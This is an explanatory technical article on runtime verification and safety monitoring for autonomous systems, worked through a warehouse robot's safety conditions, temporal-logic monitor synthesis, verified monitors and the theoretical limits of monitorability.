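# Runtime Verification and Safety Monitoring of Autonomous Systems: Checking Stimuli and Configurations Against Safety Conditions

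## Stimuli, configurations and safety monitors

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside an autonomous system and checks whether a stated safety condition still holds. If the condition fails, the monitor reports the failure or intervenes. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describes autonomous systems as ones whose software makes decisions without human control, often inside a robot and often near people. Engineers fit monitors to robots, road vehicles and aircraft, and also to AI agents that use software tools. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that studies how to check one actual run of a system against a formal specification.

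Monitors are attractive here because the other methods have limits. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct. A proof made before deployment usually covers only a model of the robot and its surroundings. A monitor checks the real machine, but only as events unfold and only from the measurements it receives, so how much assurance it can give is an open question in each case.

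### A robot and three conditions

Imagine a warehouse robot with an arm and a top speed of 1.5 m/s. Its operators want three things of it (the figures are illustrative and come from no standard):

- **Condition A:** the robot never moves faster than 0.3 m/s with its arm extended.
- **Condition B:** when the sensors detect a person within 2 m, speed falls to 0.3 m/s or less within 1.5 s.
- **Condition C:** after a tool change, the arm stays unpowered until someone records an inspection.

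Condition A forbids certain configurations of the robot, regardless of how it reached them. Condition B specifies what must follow an event. Condition C can't be checked from a single snapshot of the robot, because whether a powered arm is allowed depends on what has happened since the last tool change.

All three are configuration-level safety conditions, meaning requirements about which configurations the system may be in or how it must respond to a stimulus in a given configuration. The phrase is descriptive, and the usual terms in the literature are "properties" and "specifications".

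A robot can meet a safety condition and still be unsafe. As worded, B lets the robot hold its full 1.5 m/s until just before the deadline. By then it has covered almost 2.25 m, farther than the distance at which it detected the person. (Steady braking over the 1.5 s would take 1.35 m.) Luckcuck distinguishes verification, which checks whether a product matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is the right product for its purpose. Monitoring is verification, so if B is the wrong rule, even a flawless monitor for B can report no violation before a collision.

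### What reaches the system and what state it is in

A stimulus is anything that reaches the system from outside and may change what it does. For the robot, stimuli include a person coming into sensor range, a dispatcher's command and a message that a technician has changed the tool. Van Mierlo and Vangheluwe use the word this way in *Statecharts* for systems that run continuously and change their internal state in response to events from their environment. They add that such systems also change without input. In their example of a digital watch, the light goes out two seconds after the wearer releases the button, with no stimulus at that moment. A monitor therefore needs a record of the system's state as well as its stimuli.

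That state is called a "configuration", a term with an exact meaning in statecharts, a diagram notation that Harel (1987) introduced in *Statecharts*. *Statecharts in the Making* (Harel, 2009) recalls that the notation grew out of consulting work at Israel Aircraft Industries, whose avionics engineers were building the Lavi fighter. In an ordinary state diagram, the system is always in exactly one state. This works badly for a machine whose parts vary independently, because the diagram needs a separate box for each combination of their states. *STATEMATE* (Harel, Lachover and colleagues, 1990) describes the resulting growth in boxes as exponential.

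Statecharts avoid this by letting states contain other states, in two ways. When an "or-state" is active, exactly one of its substates is active. When an "and-state" is active, all of its substates are, side by side. The operating robot could be an and-state with four regions:

- drive: stopped, slow (up to 0.3 m/s) or fast
- arm: retracted or extended
- power: off or on
- people: clear or near

The diagram has nine basic states, which combine in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. Adding another region with two states would give eleven basic states and 48 combinations.

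*The Rhapsody Semantics of Statecharts*, by Harel and Kugler, defines the active configuration as a maximal set of states that the system can be in at the same time. The set contains the root (the state that encloses the whole diagram), exactly one substate of every or-state in the set, every substate of each and-state in the set, and nothing else. For the robot driving at full speed through an empty aisle with its arm folded and powered, the configuration is {root, operating, drive, fast, arm, retracted, power, on, people, clear}. In these terms, Condition A forbids the 4 of the 24 configurations that contain both "fast" and "extended".

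Stimuli move the system from one configuration to the next in steps. *The Statemate Semantics of Statecharts* (Kästner, 2002) describes each run as the system's response to a sequence of external stimuli, with a snapshot of the system between steps. Within a step, each region handles the stimulus independently. In the text-based version of statecharts from W3C (2015), the web standards body, one region may change state in response to an event while another does not, and the system discards the event if no active state has a matching transition. When a person walks up to the robot, the people region goes from "clear" to "near" and the arm region does not change. The drive region remains in "fast" until the wheels have slowed.

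The timing of a monitor's readings matters. In Rhapsody, the modelling tool that Harel and Kugler describe, a step takes real time and consists of smaller microsteps. Some rules, such as the rule that an or-state has exactly one active substate, hold at the start and end of a step but not necessarily in between. Suppose one command makes the robot fold its arm and speed up, and the software marks the drive as "fast" an instant before it marks the arm as "retracted". A monitor that reads the configuration in that instant detects a breach of condition A. Whether this is a false alarm depends on where the physical arm was.

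The other detail is that, in the same tool, an event waits in a queue before the software handles it, and many steps can run in the meantime. The message "person detected" may therefore sit in the robot for some time before anything in the configuration changes. The 1.5 s in condition B runs from the detection, so a monitor that starts its clock when the software takes up the message will be too lenient by the length of the wait.

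The statechart sense of "configuration" is too narrow for autonomous systems. The statechart literature also has a broader term, "status", which for Harel and Kugler includes the active states, stored data values, the connections between objects and the contents of the event queues. This is close to what is needed, but it has no separate place for permissions or for the world outside the software. In the wider sense, a configuration is how the whole system is arranged at one moment: its active modes, its components and their connections, its settings and permissions and, where relevant, its position relative to its surroundings. A robot's configuration changes when its gripper is replaced with a cutter, even if its modes stay the same, and an AI agent's configuration changes when it loses permission to delete files.

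### Traces, verdicts and the monitor's loop

A trace is the recorded sequence of stimuli, actions and configurations in one run. *Runtime Monitoring*, a method description from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), defines it slightly more narrowly, as time-stamped values that the system either received as stimuli or produced as outputs. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The restriction to finite traces matters because a run may go on indefinitely, but at any moment the monitor has only the beginning of the run.

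Two verdicts are not enough. If the robot has kept condition A for an hour, "satisfied" would still be wrong, because the robot may breach the condition in the next second. Leucker and Schallhart therefore ask for at least three verdicts, which are true (satisfied), false (violated) and inconclusive (still undecided). They also set two requirements. Impartiality means that the monitor must not answer true or false while some continuation of the trace could still lead to a different verdict. Anticipation means that it must give the definite answer as soon as every continuation leads to it.

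Here are five moments from a trace of the robot.

| Time (s) | Stimulus | Speed (m/s) | Arm | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | none | 1.2 | retracted, powered | A, B and C undecided |
| 4.0 | person detected at 1.8 m | 1.2 | retracted, powered | all undecided; B now has a deadline at 5.5 s |
| 5.2 | none | 0.3 | retracted, powered | all undecided; the robot has met the deadline |
| 60.0 | tool change | 0.0 | retracted, unpowered | all undecided |
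| 75.0 | command to power the arm | 0.0 | retracted, powered | C violated; A and B undecided |

The monitor never returns "satisfied" for these conditions while the robot can keep running, because each condition applies for as long as the robot runs. It can return "satisfied" only when nothing that happens later could violate the condition. For example, "The arm stays unpowered until the first inspection" is permanently satisfied once the inspection is recorded with the arm still off.

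If the robot in the second row had still been moving at 1.2 m/s at 5.4 s, no real brakes could have slowed it to 0.3 m/s by 5.5 s. But a monitor that has only the wording of B would stay undecided until 5.5 s, because B allows a trace in which the speed drops instantly. To warn earlier, the monitor needs a model of how the robot moves.

Online monitoring checks the system during the run by repeating a cycle, while offline monitoring applies the same check to a stored log. In each cycle, the monitor first observes the system through its sensors, such as wheel sensors that give a speed, a joint sensor that gives an angle and a laser scanner that gives a cloud of points. It then abstracts, which means turning these readings into the terms of the condition, such as "fast", "extended" or "person within 2 m". The observation function maps what happens in the system to what the monitor receives,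 and a mistake in it carries over into the verdict. If the wheel sensor reads 0.02 m/s low, a true speed of 0.31 m/s arrives as 0.29 m/s, and the monitor misses a breach of condition A.

After that the monitor updates its memory. Condition A needs none. Condition B needs a single timer, which starts when the sensors detect a person while the robot is moving faster than 0.3 m/s and clears when the speed has come down. One timer is enough even if several people appear, because the oldest deadline expires first and a single slow moment meets the requirement for all earlier detections. Condition C needs one bit, which a tool change sets and an inspection record clears. The general aim is to update a small memory with each new observation and never reread the trace. Leucker and Schallhart point out that a backwards search could force the monitor to store the whole history. They also note that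 the monitor is part of the running system, so its use of memory and processor time should disturb that system as little as possible.

Whether condition C concerns history or configuration depends on what the robot's own software stores. The monitor keeps a bit for C, but if the robot's software kept an "awaiting inspection" flag, C would become a condition of the same type as A, forbidding any configuration with that flag set and the arm powered. A separate copy in the monitor is still worth having if a restart can wipe the robot's flag without wiping the monitor's copy.

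The monitor computes a verdict from its memory and the latest observation, then reacts. In passive detection, it raises an alarm or writes a log entry and leaves the run as it is. Leucker and Schallhart count only this as runtime verification proper. In runtime enforcement, the monitor blocks or changes an action so that the run does not break the condition, for instance by refusing the command at 75 s. In a runtime assurance design, it hands control from an untrusted controller to a simpler, trusted one (the fallback controller) while the robot is still safe.

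### Compared with testing and model checking

A tester chooses the stimuli, whereas a monitor observes only those that occur during operation. To test the digital watch, Van Mierlo and Vangheluwe press a simulated button after one second, release it 1.6 seconds later and check that the watch has entered its time-editing state. AIT notes that runtime monitoring does not generate stimuli or address coverage (how much of the system's possible behaviour the runs have exercised), and that engineers often combine it with methods that do. If the robot meets nobody during a shift, the absence of violations of condition B provides no evidence about its braking.

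A monitor can stay in a product for the product's whole life, whereas a test campaign ends. Leucker and Schallhart say that one may think of this as "testing forever", which makes it complete in a certain sense. It is complete only in that the monitor checks every run that occurs, and a violation may already have happened by the time the monitor reports it.

Model checking goes at the problem from the other end. An engineer builds a mathematical model of the system, and a program examines every run that the model allows. In the notation of Leucker (2023), L(S) is the set of runs of the model S and L(φ) is the set of runs that satisfy the specification φ, and model checking asks whether

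L(S) ⊆ L(φ),

that is, whether all the runs of the model are good ones. A monitor has one finite trace w and, in the simplest case, asks only whether w ∈ L(φ), with L(φ) now taken as a set of finite traces. The second question is much cheaper. Leucker and Schallhart give the standard results for nondeterministic finite automata, a simple type of abstract machine often used to represent such sets: membership of one word is NLOGSPACE-complete, which puts it among the problems that computers solve efficiently, while inclusion of one set in another is PSPACE-complete, a class for which nobody has an efficient general method.

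A runtime monitor checks only the run that takes place, so it misses faults that would appear only in other runs. Harel's group built a tool called STATEMATE that could run all scenarios of a statechart model. Harel and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable, so the method suits only critical and well-isolated parts. A search of one such part, the trigger mechanism of a missile system already in service, revealed a sequence of events, unknown to the design team, that led to the firing of a missile. A monitor on that missile could have detected the sequence only while it was taking place. The same paper describes "watchdog" statecharts, small extra diagrams that enter a special state when some unwanted situation arises. These are essentially monitors, but the engineers attached them to a model and then searched for a run that would trigger them.

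Model checking also leaves a gap between the model and the machine. Leucker observes that a program verified in advance may still go wrong at runtime, because the compiler has a bug or the environment differs from what the engineers expected. Luckcuck calls the environmental part of this the "reality gap" and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems. Models are still useful for robots. Luckcuck also cites work by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a low-fidelity simulation. But a monitor can check a trace without a model of the system, so it can be used on components whose internals nobody can inspect. It can also check, during operation, the assumptions about the environment that a proof relied on.

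### Origins

The idea of a small program that keeps a system from taking forbidden actions comes from computer security. The usual starting point is the reference monitor described in Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), prepared for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a tamper-proof component that allows or denies every attempt by a user or program to reach a file or other resource, and is small enough to analyse. Runtime verification got its name much later, from a different community. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu edited the proceedings of the first Workshop on Runtime Verification, held in Paris on 23 July 2001 alongside a conference on computer-aided verification. The papers listed in dblp's *1st RV@CAV 2001* include work on assertions in Java programs and on checking finite traces with automata. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci,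 Falcone and colleagues, 2018), the workshop became a yearly conference in 2010.

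## How a written safety condition becomes a monitor

Conditions like A, B and C usually come from a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could do harm. Engineers restate the results as formulas, and a generator program turns each formula into a monitor.

### From a hazard to a condition

In HAZOP (short for "hazard and operability study"), an analyst goes through a design piece by piece and uses guide words such as "no", "late" or "more" to imagine how each piece could deviate from its intended behaviour. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) adapts this to robots, with tables of guide words for use cases, messages and state machines. If the warehouse robot's inspection record is "late", the arm receives power with an unchecked tool attached, which is the hazard behind condition C. If there is "no" tool-change message, the same hazard follows,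 but a monitor for C can't detect it because the event that should start the rule never arrives. The method is simple to learn, but its main limit, according to the same paper, is the expertise needed to turn the tables into well-formulated hazards.

A framework called SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework) continues from there. LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a description by the French laboratory that developed it, starts with a HAZOP-type analysis and protects invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every moment. LAAS expresses the safety rules in terms of observable variables of the system and its environment. This restriction matters a great deal. "The arm injures someone" is a hazard, but no sensor on the robot measures injury. Speed and arm extension are measurable, so the hazard becomes

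not (arm extended and speed > 0.3 m/s),

which is condition A. The invariant is a stand-in for the hazard, and somebody had to choose the 0.3. A hazard with no measurable stand-in needs some other protection. SMOF then uses a model checker to find interventions that come before the invariant fails and still let the robot do its job. LAAS has applied it to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

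STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts from the losses that must not occur and works down to individual commands. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, carry it all the way to formulas for a car's automatic emergency braking. One loss is injury in a collision, and a hazard that leads to it is too short a distance to the object ahead. The braking controller has a status signal that is 0 when it is not braking and 1, 2 or 3 when it is. If the speed controller keeps the throttle open while the car brakes, the brakes may fail under the strain. The analysis gives three possible causes, each with its own check:

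- The speed controller ignores the signal. Check: whenever the signal is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle is off.
- The network delays the signal. Check: successive packets arrive less than a set time apart.
- The braking controller never updates the signal. Check: whenever deceleration exceeds a set value, the signal is not 0.

When Gautham and colleagues injected the third fault into a simulation, the distance to the object ahead fell to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. The monitor at the braking controller had reported the fault much earlier. The monitor at the speed controller reported nothing because the signal it received was 0, which satisfied its formula. So where to attach a monitor is also part of the specification.

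### A condition about the past

Condition C needs a language that can refer to earlier events. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977 for specifying programs, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The one that fits here is "since", written S. The formula p S q is true now if q was true at some moment up to now and p has been true at every moment after it. Condition C becomes

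always (power → (¬change S inspect)),

where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". In words: whenever the arm is powered, no tool change has occurred since the last inspection.

Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, generate monitors for formulas of this kind. Their method works because a program can update "since" by looking back a single step. Here the one bit that condition C needs is true while the robot may power its arm:

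bit now = inspection now, or (bit before and no tool change now).

Here is the monitor on a four-step trace. The bit starts as true.

| Step | Stimulus | Arm | Bit | Condition C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inspection | unpowered | true | no violation |
| 2 | command to power the arm | powered | true | no violation |
| 3 | tool change | unpowered | false | no violation |
| 4 | command to power the arm | powered | false | violated |

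The tool change at step 3 is allowed because the arm is off. If a technician had changed the tool while the arm was on, the violation would have occurred one step earlier.

The bit's starting value is a design choice. Havelund and Roşu distinguish a strong "since", which requires an inspection somewhere in the trace, from a weak one, which is also true if no tool change has ever occurred. In the monitor, the only difference is whether the bit starts as false or true. Condition C restricts the robot only after a tool change, so the weak version matches its wording. But if the monitor restarts and loses its memory between a tool change and the inspection, a bit that starts as true would let the arm power up without being inspected. Starting with false is safer, though it requires one extra inspection after each restart.

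A similar choice arises when events arrive together. If a network delay delivers a tool change and an inspection in the same reading, the rule above sets the bit to true, although the change may have come second. Havelund and Roşu also define an interval operator, [inspect, change), whose update rule is "(bit before or inspection now) and no tool change now". This rule would set the bit to false. The two rules give the same results whenever the events arrive separately, so ordinary testing could easily miss the difference.

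The generator numbers all the parts of any past-time formula, from the whole formula down to basic facts such as "power", and gives each part two bits, one for its current value and one for its previous value. At each event, the monitor computes the smallest parts first and works up to the whole formula. A formula with parts numbered 0 to m needs 2(m + 1) bits, and checking n events takes time proportional to n × m. Condition C has six parts without the outer "always" (the implication, power, "since", ¬change, change and inspect), so it needs 12 bits. Havelund and Roşu note that one bit per temporal operator is enough, which reduces condition C to the single bit in the table.

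Such monitors are fast. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) reports that Reelay, a library of past-time monitors, takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. A robot controller that runs 100 times a second has 10 million nanoseconds per cycle.

The generated code can run in a separate process that receives events from the system, or engineers can insert it into the program itself. Inserted code has access to the exact point where each event occurred and can interrupt the program on a violation. It also slows the program, which is why Havelund and Roşu put so much effort into removing bits and operations that look negligible.

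### Conditions about the future

Some rules are easier to write in terms of future events. "The arm stays unpowered until the first inspection" is ¬power U inspect, where U means "until". LTL defines the truth of such formulas on infinite runs, so Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart adapt it to the three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. A finite trace gets the verdict "satisfied" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. A trace with the verdict "violated" is called a bad prefix.

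A monitor can't try out infinitely many continuations at runtime, so the generator does the work in advance:

1. It translates the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata, which are finite machines that accept or reject infinite sequences.
2. In each automaton, it marks the states from which at least one acceptable infinite continuation exists.
3. It treats the marked states as accepting states for finite traces. If the formula's automaton rejects the trace so far, no continuation can satisfy the formula and the verdict is "violated". If the negation's automaton rejects it, the verdict is "satisfied". If both accept, the verdict is "undecided".
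4. It makes both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state, then combines them and removes redundant states.

For the arm rule, the resulting monitor has three states. It starts in "undecided" and stays there while the arm is off and nobody has recorded an inspection. An inspection moves it to "satisfied", and powering the arm without one moves it to "violated". The monitor never leaves either state, so monitoring can stop once it reaches one. Bauer and colleagues work through the same formula for a C++ program that must not start a thread before initialisation has finished.

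The resulting monitor gives each definite verdict at the earliest event that justifies it, but it can be very large. Translating the formula into automata can increase its size exponentially, and making the automata deterministic can do so again, so the worst case is doubly exponential. To check whether this happens in practice, Bauer and colleagues took 97 usable LTL formulas from a public collection of real specifications. For 54 of them, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. The other 43 produced a monitor with a single state that always outputs "undecided", because no finite trace can settle such a formula. Where a full table would be too big, the monitor can skip the second expansion and track the set of states that the smaller, nondeterministic automata could be in, though this takes more computation at each event.

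Ulus combines past and future monitoring for robots that predict their own movements. A past-time monitor checks what has happened, and the system supplies predicted trajectories for what may happen next. Each prediction is finite, so the software can reverse it, replace "until" with "since" and run an ordinary past-time monitor from the last predicted state back to the present. The computing time is no longer negligible. Ulus mentions thousands of predictions with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, 1,000 predictions of 300 states would take 30 milliseconds, or three cycles of that 100-per-second controller.

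### Deadlines and data

Plain LTL can express that something happens later, but it has no direct way to say how much later in seconds. Metric temporal logic attaches time bounds to the operators. Condition B becomes

always (person → eventually within 1.5 s (speed ≤ 0.3)).

B can also be stated in terms of the past. It fails exactly when the robot's speed has stayed above 0.3 m/s since some detection at least 1.5 s ago, so one timer is enough to monitor it. Other timed formulas may need a list of open deadlines, and how to keep that list short is a research problem. Thati and Rosu (2005) describe one procedure for metric formulas but decline to call it a monitoring procedure, because it has to store the entire trace.

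The other thing missing so far is data. For a fleet of robots, condition C has to hold for each robot r separately:

for every r, always (power(r) → (¬change(r) S inspect(r))).

If the monitor kept a single bit for the whole fleet, an inspection of robot 7 would also clear robot 3. Metric first-order temporal logic combines quantifiers like "for every r" with time bounds. Schneider, Basin and colleagues (2019), in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, illustrate it with the rule that each event A(x) must be followed one or two time units later by an event B(x, y) for some y. In their example, A(d) and A(e) arrive at time 1, B(d, f) at time 2 and B(e, f) at time 5. B(e, f) is too late, so e breaks the rule.

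The window for e closes after time 3, but the monitor reports the violation only at time 5, when the next event arrives, because it has no clock of its own and takes the time from event timestamps. If such a monitor checked condition B and a broken sensor stopped sending events, the missed deadline would go unreported until another event arrived. Adding a regular clock tick to the event stream solves this.

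Another way to handle data is to run one small monitor for each value. Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, do this in PyMOP, a tool for Python programs. One of its rules flags programs that check their permission for a file and then open it, a known security hole because an attacker can swap the file in between. If a program checks file 2 and then opens file 1, a monitor that ignores the file names would raise a false alarm. PyMOP avoids this by splitting the trace into one slice per file, so that neither slice contains a check followed by an opening. It has five algorithms for this, four of which run online. On 1,463 open-source projects, the most complex online algorithm was the fastest in 69.3% of cases, but in 849 projects all four finished within two seconds of one another.

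### Margins

A robot moving at 0.29 m/s with its arm extended and one moving at 0.05 m/s both comply with condition A, but an engineer would like to tell them apart. Signal temporal logic allows this because its basic statements, such as speed ≤ 0.3, compare measured quantities with thresholds. In *An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification*, Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues (2018) define the robustness degree of a run as its distance from the nearest violating run if it satisfies the formula, and minus its distance from the nearest satisfying run if it doesn't.

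For condition A, the margin at each moment is 0.3 minus the speed while the arm is extended, and the margin of the run is the lowest of these values. Speeds of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.31 m/s with the arm out give margins of 0.08, 0.02 and −0.01, so the run's margin is −0.01 and it violates the condition. While the arm is retracted, the condition places no limit on speed and those moments don't count. (This treats the arm's position as a plain fact. If the joint angle were also a measured signal, the distance would have to include it.)

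The margin also helps with sensor error. If the wheel sensor may read up to 0.02 m/s low, a measured margin above 0.02 m/s shows that condition A holds despite the error.

Many tools compute the margin directly from the wording of the formula, taking the larger margin for "or" and the smaller for "and". This is quick but can give the wrong margin. The formula "speed ≤ 0.3 or speed > 0.3" is always true, so its margin should be infinite, but this method gives zero at a speed of exactly 0.3. Jakšić and colleagues avoid the problem by translating the formula into an automaton, putting a distance on each transition and finding the shortest path that fits the trace. Equivalent formulas then get the same margin. However, their automaton handles time bounds by counting steps, so at 100 samples a second it has to count 150 steps for the 1.5 s in condition B.

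The languages differ a lot in how much computation monitoring takes. In the table below, MonPoly is an established monitor for metric first-order formulas, and VeriMon is the monitor by Schneider and colleagues. Both speeds are for a single formula with past and future operators.

| Type of formula | Memory | Work per event |
|---|---|---|
| Past-time LTL | one bit per temporal operator | proportional to the formula's length |
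| Future-time LTL | one current state and a transition table, doubly exponential at worst | one table lookup |
| With deadlines | one timer for B; in general, a list of open deadlines | grows with that list |
| With data | tables of the values still relevant | about 0.04 ms in MonPoly, 0.25 ms in VeriMon |
| With margins | one number for A; more with time bounds | one subtraction and one comparison for A |

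Monitoring conditions A, B and C on a single robot is not a burden. When conditions involve data, the monitor's memory use becomes hard to predict because it depends on how many robots, files or people appear in the trace, which the engineer may not know in advance.

### What a generated monitor guarantees

Bauer and colleagues prove that, for every finite trace, their monitor outputs the verdict that the three-valued definition assigns to that trace. The proof therefore covers traces that nobody thought to test, but it does not show that the formula expresses what the engineers wanted or that the trace matches what happened.

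Shen and colleagues have some evidence on the first point. PyMOP helped them find 121 suspected bugs, and they reported 93 to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12. The monitor may still have been right in the rejected cases, because a program can break a written rule in a way that its developers consider harmless. The simulated braking fault illustrates the problem with the trace. The speed controller's monitor gave the right verdict for the signal it received, but that signal was false.

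A third gap lies between the method on paper and the code that runs. Even the paper version can contain slips. In the 2002 article by Havelund and Roşu, the printed one-step rule for weak "since" refers back to the strong version. On a run with no tool change and no inspection, that rule gives true at the first step and false at the second, whereas their own definition gives true at both. (The code generator in the article handles a different set of operators, so the slip doesn't reach it.)

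### Monitors with machine-checked proofs

One remedy is to prove the monitor correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Schneider and colleagues did this for VeriMon in Isabelle, with about 3,000 lines of definitions and proofs. Isabelle then generated the executable program from the verified definitions. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2026) contains the current version of the formal proof.

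The theorem guarantees that everything VeriMon reports is correct and that it eventually reports every result the trace determines. This is weaker than the guarantee of Bauer and colleagues, who require each verdict as early as possible. VeriMon waits until a time window has closed and gives its results in order, even if an early event has already determined the result. It also accepts only formulas whose results fit in finite tables, which excludes ¬A(x), for example, because it is true of infinitely many values of x.

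The original VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second on the test formula, against 23,000 for MonPoly. *VeriMon*, by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, describes its later development into what they call an expressive and efficient monitor. Even a slow verified monitor is useful for checking fast ones. Schneider and colleagues generated random formulas and traces, compared the monitors' outputs, and found two errors in MonPoly. MonPoly sometimes reported an extra violation at a position beyond the end of the trace, and an error in a heavily optimised part of its code gave wrong results for certain formulas that combine "and not" with "since". They also found three kinds of discrepancy in another monitor, DejaVu, all in formulas with equalities, which they considered less serious.

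VeriMon's proof doesn't cover the components that read the formula and the event log, which come from MonPoly, or the about 130 lines of code that connect them to the verified core. If the log reader drops an event, the proof guarantees correct results only for the trace without that event.

Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2024), in *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, verify a checker rather than the monitor itself. Their monitor, WhyMon, produces a proof tree explaining each verdict, and the checker examines the tree. Developers can then optimise WhyMon freely, because the checker would reject a tree that doesn't support its verdict.

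*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a verified monitor, written in the proof assistant Lean, for robots that work next to people. The monitor takes the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal, and assigns one of four risk levels: safe, warning, danger or emergency. It then selects the mildest action that the policy allows at that level, from carrying on to an emergency stop. The proofs show, among other things, that the monitor never lets the robot continue when the policy forbids it and never intervenes more severely than the policy requires. Each decision depends only on the current reading, so the design suits rules like condition A but would need memory to handle conditions B and C.

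Rashid's proof does not cover the sensors or whether the thresholds are right. The stopping distance is meant to be smaller than the warning distance, but the data structure that stores them does not check this. If an installer enters a stopping distance of 5 cm, the monitor applies the policy correctly but stops the robot too late.

*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an architecture in which a formally verified monitor supervises unverified robot software. The verified property covers only basic safety behaviour. According to the paper, a full safety case would also have to define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance, and the architecture doesn't formally establish how the safety of the whole robot follows from the interaction between the monitor and the software.

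## What theory says a monitor cannot detect

A monitor observes only the beginning of a single run, and often only part of that. There are therefore some verdicts that no monitor can reach, even one with a machine-checked proof.

### Safety and liveness

Theorists sort conditions by whether a finite trace can break them. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property P as a set of infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which nothing can repair it:

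if σ ∉ P, then for some i, every continuation β of the first i steps of σ gives a run outside P.

Those first i steps are a bad prefix. Conditions A, B and C are all safety properties in this sense.

A property P is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P, so no finite trace can violate it. "The robot eventually recharges" is an example, because a robot that has not yet recharged could still do so later. The names are slightly misleading, because a robot that never recharges may well endanger people, yet the requirement that it eventually recharge is not a "safety property".

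Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the earlier rule that the arm stays unpowered until the first inspection has two parts. The safety part is that nobody powers the arm before that inspection, and the liveness part is that an inspection eventually takes place. A monitor that looks for violations checks only the safety part, so it never reports that an inspection is missing.

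### The robot that eventually docks

Now consider the rule "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually docks", or

always (low → eventually dock).

No finite trace can confirm or refute the rule that the robot eventually docks after every low-battery moment. After any trace, the robot could dock at the next moment and never have a low battery again, so every low-battery moment would be followed by a docking and the run would satisfy the rule. The battery could instead be low at the next moment and the robot never dock again, which would violate the rule. The correct verdict is therefore always "undecided", however long the robot has gone without docking.

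Adding a deadline makes violations detectable. The bad prefixes of "Whenever the battery becomes low, the robot docks within ten minutes" are the traces in which ten minutes have passed since a low-battery warning with no docking. A monitor with a clock can report the violation when the time is up. As with condition A, it still can't confirm the rule while the robot keeps running.

A drawback of the deadline is that somebody has to choose it. If it is ten minutes, a robot that docks after ten minutes and twenty seconds breaks the new rule but not the old one, so the alarm may have no practical importance. If the battery lasts only six minutes after the warning, the robot will have been stranded for four minutes when the monitor raises the alarm.

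### Monitorability

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) uses a definition of monitorability from Pnueli and Zaks. A property is monitorable after a finite trace σ if some finite continuation of σ would settle the verdict as either "satisfied" or "violated". The property is monitorable if this holds after every finite trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use the term "ugly prefix" for a trace after which no definite verdict is possible, so a monitorable property is one with no ugly prefixes. For the docking rule without a deadline, even the empty trace is an ugly prefix. Bauer and colleagues' generator produces a monitor with a single state for this kind of formula.

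| Condition | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fast with the arm extended (A) | yes | no | yes |
| Docks within ten minutes of a low-battery warning | yes | no | yes |
| An inspection eventually takes place | no | yes | yes |
| The arm stays unpowered until the first inspection | yes | yes | yes |
| Whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually docks | no | no | no |

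The definition is weaker than its name suggests. Condition A meets it only because the robot could always violate the condition later. The condition in the third row is arguably worse for an operator, because the monitor can report that it has been satisfied but never that it has been violated.

Ferrando and Cardoso argue that engineers discard non-monitorable properties too readily. Their example is a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility under a rule with two branches. The radiation reading must stay low until it becomes high or medium. After a high reading, the rover must eventually receive the command to go to the decontamination zone. After a medium reading, it must go on inspecting tanks forever. The medium branch has the same defect as the docking rule, so the property as a whole is not monitorable, but the high branch can produce a verdict.

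Their tool takes the finished monitor and checks, for each undecided state, whether any path leads from it to a definite verdict. If no path does, it changes that state's output to a fourth verdict, "give up". The rover's monitor outputs "give up" after a medium reading, and the rover can then use the monitor's memory and processor time for something else. The check takes polynomial time in the size of the monitor.

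Ferrando and Cardoso suggest that such a monitor can detect that the rover does not stay in areas of high radiation. However, the monitor can only confirm this, by returning "satisfied" when the command to leave goes out. If the command never goes out and the rover stays in high radiation, the monitor remains undecided, because "eventually" has no deadline there either. Partial monitoring recovers only the verdicts that the formula allows, and this formula does not allow the alarm an operator would most want, that the rover is failing to leave.

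### Using a model to predict

The argument about the docking rule relied on both continuations being possible. If a model of the robot excludes one of them, the monitor may be able to reach a verdict. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, try this on another simulated rover in a nuclear store. They already had a design-time model of the rover in CSP, a notation for processes that exchange events, and they use it in two components. One rejects any event that the model does not allow. The other gives the usual three verdicts, but considers only the continuations that the model still allows.

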